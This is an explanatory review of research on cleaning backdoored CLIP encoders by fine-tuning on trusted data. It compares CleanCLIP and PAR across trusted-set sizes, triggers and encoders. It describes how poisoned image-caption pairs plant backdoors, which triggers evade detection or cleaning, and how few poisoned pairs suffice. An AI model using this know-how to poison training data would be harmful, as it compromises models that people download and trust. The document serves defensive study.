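# How much trusted data, and of what kind, it takes to clean backdoored CLIP encoders

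## What is a backdoored CLIP model, and how does fine-tuning on trusted data clean it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021, and developers have since used them to classify and search images and as the visual component of systems that answer questions about pictures. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained them on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, too many to check by hand. An attacker who gets a small number of altered pairs into such a collection can plant a backdoor. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but it matches pictures that contain a certain pattern, the trigger, to a caption the attacker chose.

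Training a replacement from scratch takes a lot of computing power. The largest Vision Transformer among the original CLIP models took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Several research groups have therefore tried to clean the finished model by fine-tuning it, which means briefly continuing its training on a much smaller dataset that they believe to be free of poison. Whether this is practical for anyone outside a laboratory depends on how large that dataset must be and what it must contain.

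### Matching images with captions

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. Both vectors have length one, so their inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

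Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs. Each batch contains N true pairings and N² − N false ones, and training raises the similarity of the true pairings while lowering that of the false ones. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, a paper on removing backdoors, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j, T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j, T_k\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k, T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j, T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

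Here I and T are the image and text vectors, the angle brackets stand for the inner product, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores. The first sum compares each image with every caption in the batch, and the second compares each caption with every image.

Suppose a batch has two pairs, a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog on a beach" and a photograph of a bridge with "an old stone bridge". Each photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other one, and τ is 0.1. Dividing by τ gives 3 and 1, and exponentiating gives about 20.1 and 2.7. The dog's caption therefore gets 20.1/22.8, or 88%, of the total, and the negative logarithm of 0.88 is 0.13. The other three comparisons give the same result, so the loss for the batch is 0.13. The loss would be 0.69 if all four similarities were equal, and about 0.02 if the similarity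 of the true pairs rose to 0.5. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

CLIP can classify images even though it never trains on a fixed list of categories. To do this, Radford and colleagues put each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a dog", encoded all the captions, and assigned each test image to the class whose caption vector was closest to the image's vector. This method is called zero-shot classification. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its labelled training images.

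### How a few poisoned pairs plant a backdoor

Backdoors were demonstrated before CLIP existed. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. It lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs, so a user who tested it on their own clean data would have had no reason to reject it. The paper already considered users who download trained models from online repositories.

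An attacker can backdoor an ordinary classifier by attaching false labels to images, but CLIP trains on captions instead of labels, so the attacker has to work through the contrastive loss. Bansal and colleagues added a trigger to randomly chosen training images and replaced their captions with ones about bananas. Moving each image's vector towards that of its banana caption lowers the loss on these pairs. The images might show boats, kitchens or dogs, and have little in common except the trigger, so the encoder learns to map the trigger to "banana", whatever else is in the picture.

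The loss on a poisoned pair would also fall if the text encoder moved the caption towards the picture, which would do the attacker little good. Carlini and Terzis (2021), who first worked through this problem in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, argued that varied captions make that outcome unlikely, because it is simpler for training to shift the image side than to shift every caption separately. Their measurements fit this argument. In a model with 0.01% poisoned pairs, two images that both carried the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, against roughly 0.1 for two ordinary images. Bansal and colleagues instead compared each image with its own triggered copy, on a distance scale from 0 to 4, and found an average distance of 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in a poisoned one.

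Very few poisoned pairs can be enough to plant a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues found that a model trained on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a public set of 3 million captioned web images, assigned 95% of triggered test images to "banana" when 75 of the pairs were poisoned, and 99.9% when 1,500 were.

The 95% deserves some caution, however. Carlini and Terzis used the same dataset and the same kind of image encoder, but reached only about 50% with 300 poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, they saw almost no effect when the trigger's position varied at random from picture to picture, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Carlini and Terzis trained with batches of 1,024 for 30 epochs (full passes through the data), while Bansal and colleagues used batches of 128 for 64 epochs. The optimisers and poisoned captions also differed, and neither group tested which of these differences matters.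 Bansal and colleagues also trained only one model for each number of poisoned pairs, whereas Carlini and Terzis trained 32 per setting. It seems safe to conclude that some tens to hundreds of poisoned pairs in 3 million can suffice, depending on the training recipe.

### What the standard triggers look like

Research on cleaning CLIP keeps returning to four attacks, all of which come from earlier work on image classifiers.

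The BadNet trigger, from Gu and colleagues, is a small square patch that is visible to anyone who looks for it. In the CLIP experiments, it is usually a block of coloured static that covers less than 1% of the image.

The Blended trigger covers the whole image with a faint pattern, typically random noise, that makes it look slightly grainy. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). They needed only 115 poisoned examples to make it work more than 97% of the time on the classifier they attacked.

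The WaNet trigger warps the image very slightly and adds nothing to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) asked people to tell altered images from genuine ones. The warped images fooled them 38.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for patches and 1.4% for blended patterns. Bansal and colleagues class both WaNet and Blended as invisible triggers, but on this evidence only WaNet comes close to being invisible.

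The label-consistent attack uses poisoned examples whose captions are true. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) designed the original version, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, with true labels because a human inspector could notice plainly wrong ones. In the CLIP version, the trigger is a patch much like BadNet's, and it appears only on images whose captions already mention a banana. The attack is somewhat weaker than the other three. In the models that Bansal and colleagues trained on CC3M, it succeeded on 84% of triggered images, while the others succeeded on more than 99%.

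### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR), measured before and after cleaning, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target. A defender wants it low. For example, if the target is "banana" and the model gives that label to 950 of 1,000 triggered photographs that contain no bananas, the ASR is 95%.

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary, untriggered images that the model classifies correctly. If the model gets 190 of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs right, its CA is 19%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would get about one right.

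Bansal and colleagues leave images of the target class out of the ASR. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), the other main paper on cleaning CLIP, describes it as a share of all triggered samples. With one target class in 1,000, the two counts can differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. More importantly, the ASR measures only whether the model answers with the target class. A triggered photograph of a dog that the cleaned model labels "wolf" counts as a success for the defence. The ASR would also be low if cleaning had ruined the model's encoders, so it means little without the CA.

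### The two test beds

Nearly all the evidence on cleaning comes from two kinds of poisoned model.

Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs in it. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network. The model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is only about 19%, because 3 million pairs is little training data for CLIP.

The second set-up starts from OpenAI's published model, which was trained on 400 million pairs and scores 59.6% with the same type of encoder. The researchers poison it by fine-tuning it for five epochs on a few hundred thousand CC3M pairs, some of which contain the trigger. Bansal and colleagues introduced this set-up as a more realistic case, since anyone can download the OpenAI checkpoint, tamper with it and upload it again. Singh and colleagues made it their standard, mainly to save the computation needed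 to poison a model from scratch.

| Test bed | Poisoned pairs | CA after poisoning | ASR after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on CC3M, Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 in 3 million (0.05%) | 18–19% | 84–99.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned, Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 in 500,000 (0.3%) | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuned, Singh and colleagues | 2,000 in 400,000 (0.5%) | 57–58% | 86–99.8% |

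*All rows use a ResNet-50 image encoder; the ranges run over different triggers.*

Results from one test bed may not hold on the other. A cleaning method that lowers CA by three points removes about a sixth of the weak model's accuracy and about a twentieth of the strong model's. The timing of the backdoor also differs, because the model in the first test bed learns the trigger along with everything else, while the model in the second learns it late, when it already classifies well. Neither test bed reproduces an attack that poisons web data ahead of a large training run, which would produce a strong model with the backdoor in it from the start.

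### Cleaning, and the trusted set

More training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. When Bansal and colleagues continued training with the ordinary CLIP loss on 100,000 clean pairs in their first test bed, the attack success rate (ASR) of the BadNet trigger only fell from 99.9% to 99.8%. This is probably because no clean image contains the trigger, so the loss barely depends on how the encoder would handle an image that does.

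Cleaning methods therefore add a second term to the loss that forces the encoders to change. CleanCLIP compares each image and each text with an altered copy of itself, and PAR (Perturb and Recover) pushes both encoders away from their poisoned state. Both methods keep the CLIP loss to preserve the model's ordinary ability. After CleanCLIP, the average distance between an image and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a model that never had a backdoor.

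Both terms need examples, which come from the trusted set. This is the data that a defender believes is free of poison and uses for cleaning. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 was clean. This assumption is fairly harmless in an experiment, because the researchers know which pairs they poisoned and can keep them out of the trusted set, but a defender who downloads a model doesn't know which pairs were poisoned.

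Four properties of the trusted set can affect the result, and they are easy to run together.

Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 trusted pairs on the first test bed, about 3% of the training data, and 250,000 on the second. Singh and colleagues also used 250,000, which they point out is 1/1600 of the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's model. But the trusted set is more than half as large as the set of 400,000 pairs used to introduce the backdoor.

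Likeness is how closely the trusted data resemble the poisoned data. By default, both groups took the trusted and poisoned data from CC3M, so the pictures and captions in each had the same style. Someone who downloads a model may not know what the poisoned data looked like.

Type is the form of the trusted data, which may be real image-caption pairs, images with class labels, or image-caption pairs whose images came from a text-to-image generator. Changing the type usually changes the likeness too. For example, generated images differ from CC3M's web photographs in content and style as well as in origin, so a single comparison cannot separate the effect of type from the effect of likeness.

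Purity refers to how much poison remains in a trusted set that the defender believes is clean. Checking captions against images will not always reveal this poison. Bansal and colleagues used a clean CLIP model to pick out the 10,000 worst-matched pairs in their poisoned training data. They caught 65% of the BadNet pairs but only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent ones, whose captions were true.

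## How many clean image-caption pairs do the tested methods need?

The number depends on how the defender uses the pairs. Even with the simplest method, continued training with the ordinary CLIP loss, experiments with 100,000 clean pairs have produced very different results.

### Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone

Bansal and colleagues tried this option on the models they trained from scratch on CC3M. The BadNet backdoor still worked on 99.8% of triggered images, the Blended backdoor on 99.0% and WaNet on 98.0%. Only the label-consistent attack weakened noticeably, from 83.6% to 70.1%. Clean accuracy fell by one point or less.

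Two years later, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, got a much better result from the same baseline. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained CLIP models on 500,000 CC3M pairs, then tried to remove them by fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs. Their image encoders were Vision Transformers (ViTs), which process a picture as a sequence of small tiles. On the smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning cut the ASR of BadNet from 84.5% to 13.7%, Blended from 99.7% to 2.0%, and WaNet from 93.1% to below 0.1%. On the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, the ASR after fine-tuning was higher, at 58.0% for BadNet, 14.3% for Blended and 37.7% for WaNet.

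The two groups' results may differ because Abdelraheem and colleagues changed their models much more. Their ViT-B/32 lost about ten points of clean accuracy and their ViT-L/14 about five, whereas the CC3M models lost almost none. The larger changes may have removed the backdoor along with some of the models' useful ability. A backdoor learned in a short final round of training may also be easier to remove than one learned from the beginning. Neither group varied these factors one at a time. Still, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean CC3M pairs with the CLIP loss can leave a backdoor almost intact or almost gone, so the number of pairs is hard to interpret without the other training details.

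### What CleanCLIP adds to the loss

CleanCLIP uses the same kind of pairs but adds a term that ignores which caption belongs to which image. For every image in a batch, the defender makes an altered copy with AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions such as rotations and colour changes. For every caption, a tool called EDA makes a copy in which some words are missing, swapped or replaced by synonyms. With Ĩ and T̃ for the vectors of these copies, and the other symbols as in the CLIP loss, the added term is

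$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j, \tilde{I}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j, \tilde{I}_k\rangle/\tau)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j, \tilde{T}_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j, \tilde{T}_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

The full objective is a weighted sum: λ₁ times the CLIP loss plus λ₂ times this added term. Both weights are 1 by default.

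The added term has the same form as the CLIP loss, but it compares images with images and captions with captions. In a batch with photographs of a dog and a bridge, the image part of this term falls as the dog photograph's vector moves closer to that of its distorted copy and farther from that of the distorted bridge photograph. Bansal and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a false link between something in the images and something in the captions, so training each encoder on its own kind of input should weaken it. The trusted images lack the trigger, so training on them can affect triggered images only by changing weights that the encoder uses for all images.

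With the same 100,000 pairs, the added term alone brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% for all four attacks, but clean accuracy dropped from 18–19% to 11–13%. Including the CLIP loss as well kept accuracy at 18% or above, and the ASR ended at about 10% for BadNet and Blended, 11% for the label-consistent attack and 0.1% for WaNet. The CLIP loss therefore preserves clean accuracy but leaves some of the backdoor in place.

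A larger λ₂ might make up for a smaller trusted set. When Bansal and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 8 with 100,000 pairs, the ASR of the Blended attack fell steadily and clean accuracy hardly changed. They recommend a higher weight to defenders with little data, although they did not test this on smaller sets. Raising the weight fails against some triggers. When Singh and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's model with a patch of coloured stripes and raised the weight as far as 1,000, the ASR stayed roughly constant while accuracy fell.

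### CleanCLIP with 10,000 to 100,000 pairs

Bansal and colleagues then varied the size of the trusted set on their CC3M models, each of which had seen 1,500 poisoned pairs.

| Attack | ASR, no cleaning | ASR, 10,000 pairs | ASR, 50,000 pairs | ASR, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 53.0% | 50.3% | 10.5% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
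| Label-consistent | 83.6% | 27.5% | 20.3% | 11.1% |
| Average | 95.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 7.2% |

*CleanCLIP on ResNet-50 models trained from scratch on CC3M. Average clean accuracy was 18.5%, 18.6% and 18.5% for the three sizes.*

The average attack success rate falls with more clean data, but the amount needed varies widely between attacks. After cleaning with 10,000 pairs, WaNet, which uses a slight warp as its trigger, almost never succeeded, and Blended succeeded less than 6% of the time. BadNet accounts for ten of the eleven points by which the average fell between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. A defender who knew the trigger was a slight warp could stop at 10,000 pairs, but defenders usually don't know the trigger and have to plan for the harder attacks.

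Increasing the clean set from 10,000 to 50,000 pairs lowered BadNet's ASR by less than three points, while increasing it from 50,000 to 100,000 lowered it by forty. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the ASR drops suddenly somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs or whether one of the runs was unusual. Bansal and colleagues did not try more than 100,000 pairs on these models, so it is unclear whether BadNet's ASR would have fallen further. Larger sets also bring more training updates if the number of epochs stays the same, and the test does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates.

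Using more clean pairs weakened the backdoors in these models but hardly changed their clean accuracy.

The number of pairs needed also depends on the ASR a defender will accept. At a limit of 20%, 100,000 pairs are enough for all four attacks. At 10%, that number falls just short for BadNet and the label-consistent attack. At 1%, only WaNet's ASR meets the limit, and it does so at every dataset size. None of the papers sets a limit, though OpenAI's original model, which had no backdoor, had a 0% ASR on the BadNet trigger.

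Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues give the ASR of the Blended attack after cleaning with 100,000 pairs as 7.2% in the size test and 9.8% in their main comparison. The two figures probably describe the same run, since the clean accuracy (18.14%) and the results for the other three attacks are identical in both places, so one of them is likely an error. For BadNet, the ASR at 100,000 pairs is 10.5% in the size test but 7.7% in two other experiments. One of those experiments is described as using λ₂ = 8, which could explain the lower figure, but the other is described as using λ₂ = 1, the same value as in the main comparison.

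These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the forty-point drop for BadNet, but they matter for Blended, whose ASR fell and then rose as the trusted set grew. A five-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that more data made cleaning worse or that Blended needs only 50,000 pairs.

### 250,000 pairs on OpenAI's model

Bansal and colleagues reported only one clean-set size and one attack on the stronger test bed, OpenAI's ResNet-50 model. They poisoned the model with BadNet and then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean CC3M pairs. The ASR, the share of triggered images classified as "banana", fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. CleanCLIP reached a lower ASR on the CC3M model with fewer than half as many pairs.

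Singh and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment, with their own poisoned copy of the model and a retuned version of CleanCLIP. The attack success rate for BadNet fell from 99.2% to 14.5%. This replicates the backdoor removal fairly well, but their model lost 4.5 points of accuracy, compared with only 1.4 for Bansal and colleagues' model.

A smaller set can do better if the defender accepts a larger drop in clean accuracy. In experiments by Abdelraheem and colleagues, CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs reduced BadNet's attack success rate to 4.1% on ViT-B/32 and 1.4% on ViT-L/14. Clean accuracy fell from 61.7% to 51.4% on ViT-B/32 and from 74.9% to 69.0% on ViT-L/14. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy about as much in their tests, so CleanCLIP's added term removed more of the backdoor with almost no further loss of accuracy.

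Bansal and colleagues chose 250,000 pairs as an experimental setting and did not try 100,000 or 500,000 on OpenAI's ResNet-50, so these results don't show that the model needs 250,000. Singh and colleagues adopted the same number as their default.

### How PAR perturbs and recovers

PAR makes the movement away from the poisoned model an explicit part of the objective. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and, during fine-tuning, passes each trusted pair through both the frozen copy and the model under repair. For a batch of N pairs, PAR then measures how far the vectors have moved:

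$$S_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j - I_j^{P}\rVert^2 \qquad S_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert T_j - T_j^{P}\rVert^2$$

Here I and T are the vectors from the model under repair, and the superscript P marks those from the frozen copy. The perturbation term averages the two distances, and it drops each of them once it exceeds a threshold:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{1}[S_I \le \tau_P]\,S_I + \mathbb{1}[S_T \le \tau_P]\,S_T\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}}$$

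The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ_P, which Singh and colleagues write as τ, is unrelated to the temperature in the CLIP loss. Because the objective subtracts the perturbation term, training lowers the loss by increasing the distances from the poisoned model's vectors. Once both distances exceed the threshold, only the CLIP loss remains, and the model recovers its ability to match images with captions. If either distance falls below the threshold again, the perturbation term returns.

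Most of the experiments use a threshold of 2.15, which is demanding. All vectors have length one, so each distance equals 2 minus twice the average cosine between the old and new vectors, and can range from 0 to 4. A distance of 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08. This means a picture's new vector must, on average, be at slightly more than a right angle to its old one, so the two have almost no similarity.

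Singh and colleagues assume that a movement this large destroys the backdoor, but the formula does not guarantee it. If fine-tuning applied the same large rotation to every image and caption vector, the distances would exceed the threshold, but the similarities between images and captions would stay the same, and so would the CLIP loss and the backdoor. In practice, training seems to do something else. When Singh and colleagues tracked a model whose trigger was the overlaid word "Watermarked", the CLIP loss rose sharply at first, which a pure rotation could not cause. The ASR fell as the distances grew, and it kept falling while the CLIP loss recovered. The argument for PAR therefore depends more on such experiments than on the objective itself.

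PAR avoids AutoAugment and EDA but alters the trusted images slightly, adding random noise to some and blanking out a patch of up to 1% of the picture in others. When Singh and colleagues tested these alterations on a model with a striped overlay as the trigger, PAR left an ASR of 18.7% with only the blank patches, 0.2% with only the noise and 0.1% with both.

A training step in either CleanCLIP or PAR takes about 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary CLIP step, because each method passes additional inputs through the encoders or their frozen copies. The main setting a defender chooses in PAR is the threshold. Raising it removes more of the backdoor but also lowers clean accuracy. On ViT-B/32, raising it from 2.15 to 2.3 cut the ASR of the striped patch from 50.1% to 40.6% and clean accuracy from 54.4% to 52.3%. Singh and colleagues chose 2.15 so that PAR would roughly match CleanCLIP's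 clean accuracy on the striped patch, and they kept this value for the other attacks on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

### PAR with 50,000 to 250,000 pairs

Singh and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set for two triggers, both on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model. BadNet-Stripes replaces the random static of the usual BadNet patch with coloured stripes one pixel wide. Blended-Stripes spreads similar stripes faintly over the whole image.

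| Trigger | Measure | No cleaning | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 250,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-Stripes | ASR | 99.8% | 76.8% | 56.0% | 42.4% |
| BadNet-Stripes | CA | 57.6% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 53.0% |
| Blended-Stripes | ASR | 95.6% | 13.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Blended-Stripes | CA | 57.6% | 48.4% | 48.1% | 53.5% |

*PAR with trusted pairs from CC3M, measured on ImageNet.*

As with CleanCLIP, the patch needs much more data than the overlay. Using 100,000 pairs removed the overlay backdoor (Blended-Stripes) almost completely, but the patch backdoor (BadNet-Stripes) still worked on two images in five even with 250,000 pairs.

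Singh and colleagues describe PAR as effective with as few as 100,000 pairs for BadNet and 50,000 for Blended, and they repeat this in the version published in the CVPR Findings in 2026. The claim for BadNet is hard to accept on the ImageNet figures, where the trigger still succeeded more than half of the time. It has more support on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several captions each, where they count an attack as successful if the target is among the five captions that the model ranks highest for a triggered image. By this measure, the ASR of BadNet-Stripes fell from 99.9% to 64.4% with 50,000 pairs, to 22.0% with 100,000 and to 20.9% with 250,000. A defender would see no reason to collect more than 100,000 pairs based on COCO alone, but would want more than 250,000 based on ImageNet.

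PAR reduced clean accuracy, a loss that did not appear in CleanCLIP's size test. The model lost about nine points with 50,000 or 100,000 pairs, and four or five with 250,000. This fits how PAR works. It moves the encoders equally far however small the trusted set is, then relies on the trusted pairs to restore the model's ability. A small set gives it less to work with, and also fewer updates if the number of epochs stays the same. Some of the loss is probably unavoidable at these sizes, since PAR with its default settings also took a never-poisoned model from 59.6% to 54.3%. The comparison with CleanCLIP is imperfect because its size test used the much weaker CC3M models, which had less accuracy to lose.

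Singh and colleagues, unlike Bansal and colleagues, repeated some of their runs. Over three runs with 250,000 pairs, the ASR of BadNet-Stripes had a mean of 42.4% and a standard deviation of 6.1 points, while the ASR of Blended-Stripes varied by only 0.1 points. They call the variation marginal. That is fair for clean accuracy, which varied by at most 0.6 points, and its gain of four to five points between 100,000 and 250,000 pairs is almost certainly real. It is more doubtful for the ASR of BadNet-Stripes. The difference between 100,000 and 250,000 pairs is 13.6 points, only about twice the standard deviation, which is itself a rough estimate from three runs. The 34-point difference between 50,000 and 250,000 pairs is much too large to be chance, so more data clearly helps against BadNet-Stripes, but the experiment does not show how much the last 150,000 pairs contributed.

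PAR can also weaken a backdoor more than CleanCLIP does, with less data. In Singh and colleagues' tests on Blended-Stripes, CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 61.8% with 250,000 pairs, whereas PAR reduced it to 0.5% with 100,000 pairs but lost five more points of accuracy. When both methods had 250,000 pairs against the ordinary BadNet patch, PAR left a success rate of 6.3% and CleanCLIP 14.5%, with almost equal accuracy.

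### A share of the pretraining data, or a number of pairs?

Bansal and colleagues used a trusted set equal to 3.3% of their pretraining data, CC3M, while Singh and colleagues used one equal to 1/1600, or about 0.06%, of OpenAI's. These shares differ by a factor of more than fifty, so they give very different estimates for other models. At 3.3%, OpenAI's model would need about 13 million clean pairs. At 1/1600, a CC3M model would need fewer than 1,900, although 10,000 pairs left the BadNet trigger working on half of the images.

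Bansal and colleagues also trained models on smaller parts of CC3M and cleaned each with 100,000 pairs. Their results suggest that the ratio of clean pairs to training data is a poor guide to how many clean pairs are needed.

| Pretraining pairs | Trusted pairs | Trusted pairs as a share of pretraining | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 24.7% |
| 1.5 million | 100,000 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
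| 3 million | 100,000 | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| 400 million (OpenAI) | 250,000 | 0.06% | 17% |

*BadNet with 1,500 poisoned pairs in every row. In the last row, the poisoned pairs were part of a later fine-tuning set of 500,000.*

Across the first three rows, the trusted set stays the same size while its share of the pretraining data shrinks, and cleaning works better each time. If the share determined the result, cleaning would work worse each time. Bansal and colleagues explain the trend by the poisoning rate, which falls from 0.3% to 0.05% as the pretraining set grows. That explanation fits the results, but the rate and the size of the pretraining set change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

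The models in the first and last rows were both trained on a set of 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. One model had no other training, and the other had already been trained on 400 million pairs. After cleaning, their ASRs were 24.7% and 17%, and a larger λ₂ lowered the first to 14%. The 400 million earlier pairs do not seem to have made the backdoor much harder to remove. The comparison is rough because the trusted sets and training schedules also differed, but it suggests that the data that introduced the backdoor matter more than the total amount of pretraining.

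The absolute number of pairs is the better guide. Against the ordinary BadNet patch, CleanCLIP with 100,000 to 250,000 pairs from CC3M left an attack success rate of about 1% to 17% across three image encoders and two kinds of test bed, except on the model trained on only 500,000 pairs. These pair counts partly reflect what the researchers chose to try. Against the striped patch, 250,000 pairs were too few for either method on ResNet-50.

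The number may also be too low for a large model that learned its backdoor during pretraining. Singh and colleagues tested one model that had learned its backdoor this way, training it from scratch on a million CC3M pairs with the Blended trigger. PAR, with its default settings, lowered the ASR from 91.3% to 0.0%. But this model classified only 5.9% of ImageNet images correctly before cleaning, and PAR also completely removed the Blended backdoor from OpenAI's model. A CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs, with poisoned pairs throughout, could need more than 250,000 clean pairs, but these experiments don't show how many more.

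## Why does the number change with the attack, the encoder and the training schedule?

Singh and colleagues cleaned nearly all their models with 250,000 CC3M pairs, so their results show what matters besides the size of the trusted set. CleanCLIP left attack success rates (ASRs) between 0% and 91%, depending on the trigger and the image encoder. For one trigger on one encoder, changing only the learning rate lowered the ASR from 89% to 17%. A defender usually knows the encoder and can choose the training schedule, but the attacker chooses the trigger.

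### Structured triggers

BadNet-Stripes and Blended-Stripes belong to a group that Singh and colleagues call structured triggers, which replace the random noise of the usual attacks with regular patterns. The striped patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, and the other structured triggers are overlays. An overlay mixes a pattern N into an image I with a weight n:

$$I_{\text{triggered}} = (1-n)\,I + n\,N$$

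The usual random noise has a weight of 0.2. The stripes have a weight of only 0.03, which makes them very faint. A pattern of low-contrast triangles has a weight of 0.15 and simulates a kind of watermark. The last overlay is the word "Watermarked" in red, with a weight of 0.5 on the pixels the letters cover and 0 elsewhere.

| Trigger | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
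| BadNet, random patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| BadNet-Stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended, random noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended-Stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Blended-Triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Blended-Text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, cleaned with 250,000 CC3M pairs. Clean accuracy was about 57–58% before cleaning and 53–54% afterwards, for both methods and all triggers.*

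CleanCLIP trains the image encoder to give similar vectors to a picture and a copy altered by AutoAugment, which should teach it to ignore those alterations. Singh and colleagues think random noise is similar enough to the alterations that the encoder learns to ignore it too. Stripes, triangles and letters are still present in the altered copy, so this training doesn't teach the encoder to ignore them.

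They tested this explanation by adding stripes to CleanCLIP's set of alterations. This lowered the ASR of Blended-Stripes to 0.1%, compared with 61.8% without the added stripes, and clean accuracy did not drop. The ASR of Blended-Text, whose trigger does not resemble stripes, fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP can therefore remove a structured trigger if the defender alters the trusted images in a similar way, but this requires knowing roughly what the trigger looks like.

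The account probably doesn't explain everything. AutoAugment's standard operations are geometric distortions and changes of colour, contrast and sharpness. None of them adds noise, so it isn't obvious why they should weaken a noise trigger in particular. PAR uses neither AutoAugment nor EDA, yet it also left nearly seven times as much of the striped patch as of the random one. Models may learn the stripes more firmly, or PAR may have a similar bias, since it adds random noise to some of the trusted images.

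RoCLIP, a method for training CLIP on poisoned data that Singh and colleagues adapted to fine-tuning, uses the same strong alterations as CleanCLIP but also fits the account poorly. It left an ASR of 75.1% for the random patch and only 7.0% for Blended-Stripes, roughly the reverse of what the account predicts. This is weak evidence, because the method uses the poisoned pairs instead of a trusted set and lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

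The attacker's choice of target caption also matters. Against BadNet-Stripes, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 37.7% when the target was "refrigerator" and 72.9% when it was "strawberry". PAR left 34.4% and 28.8%, respectively. Singh and colleagues did not repeat the CleanCLIP runs, so some of this spread may be chance. But most experiments used "banana" as the target, and the spread is large enough that their results may not hold for another word.

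### Other image encoders

Singh and colleagues also tried the striped patch on two Vision Transformers from OpenAI and on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP whose training loss scores each image-caption pair separately as a match or mismatch.

| Image encoder | CA before cleaning | CleanCLIP: ASR | CleanCLIP: CA | PAR: ASR | PAR: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.6% | 62.3% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 53.0% |
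| ViT-B/32 | 59.8% | 86.8% | 54.7% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.5% | 84.5% | 68.7% | 0.0% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 56.8% | 70.2% | 36.6% | 70.1% |

*BadNet-Stripes, cleaned with CC3M pairs. The ASR before cleaning was at least 99% for every encoder.*

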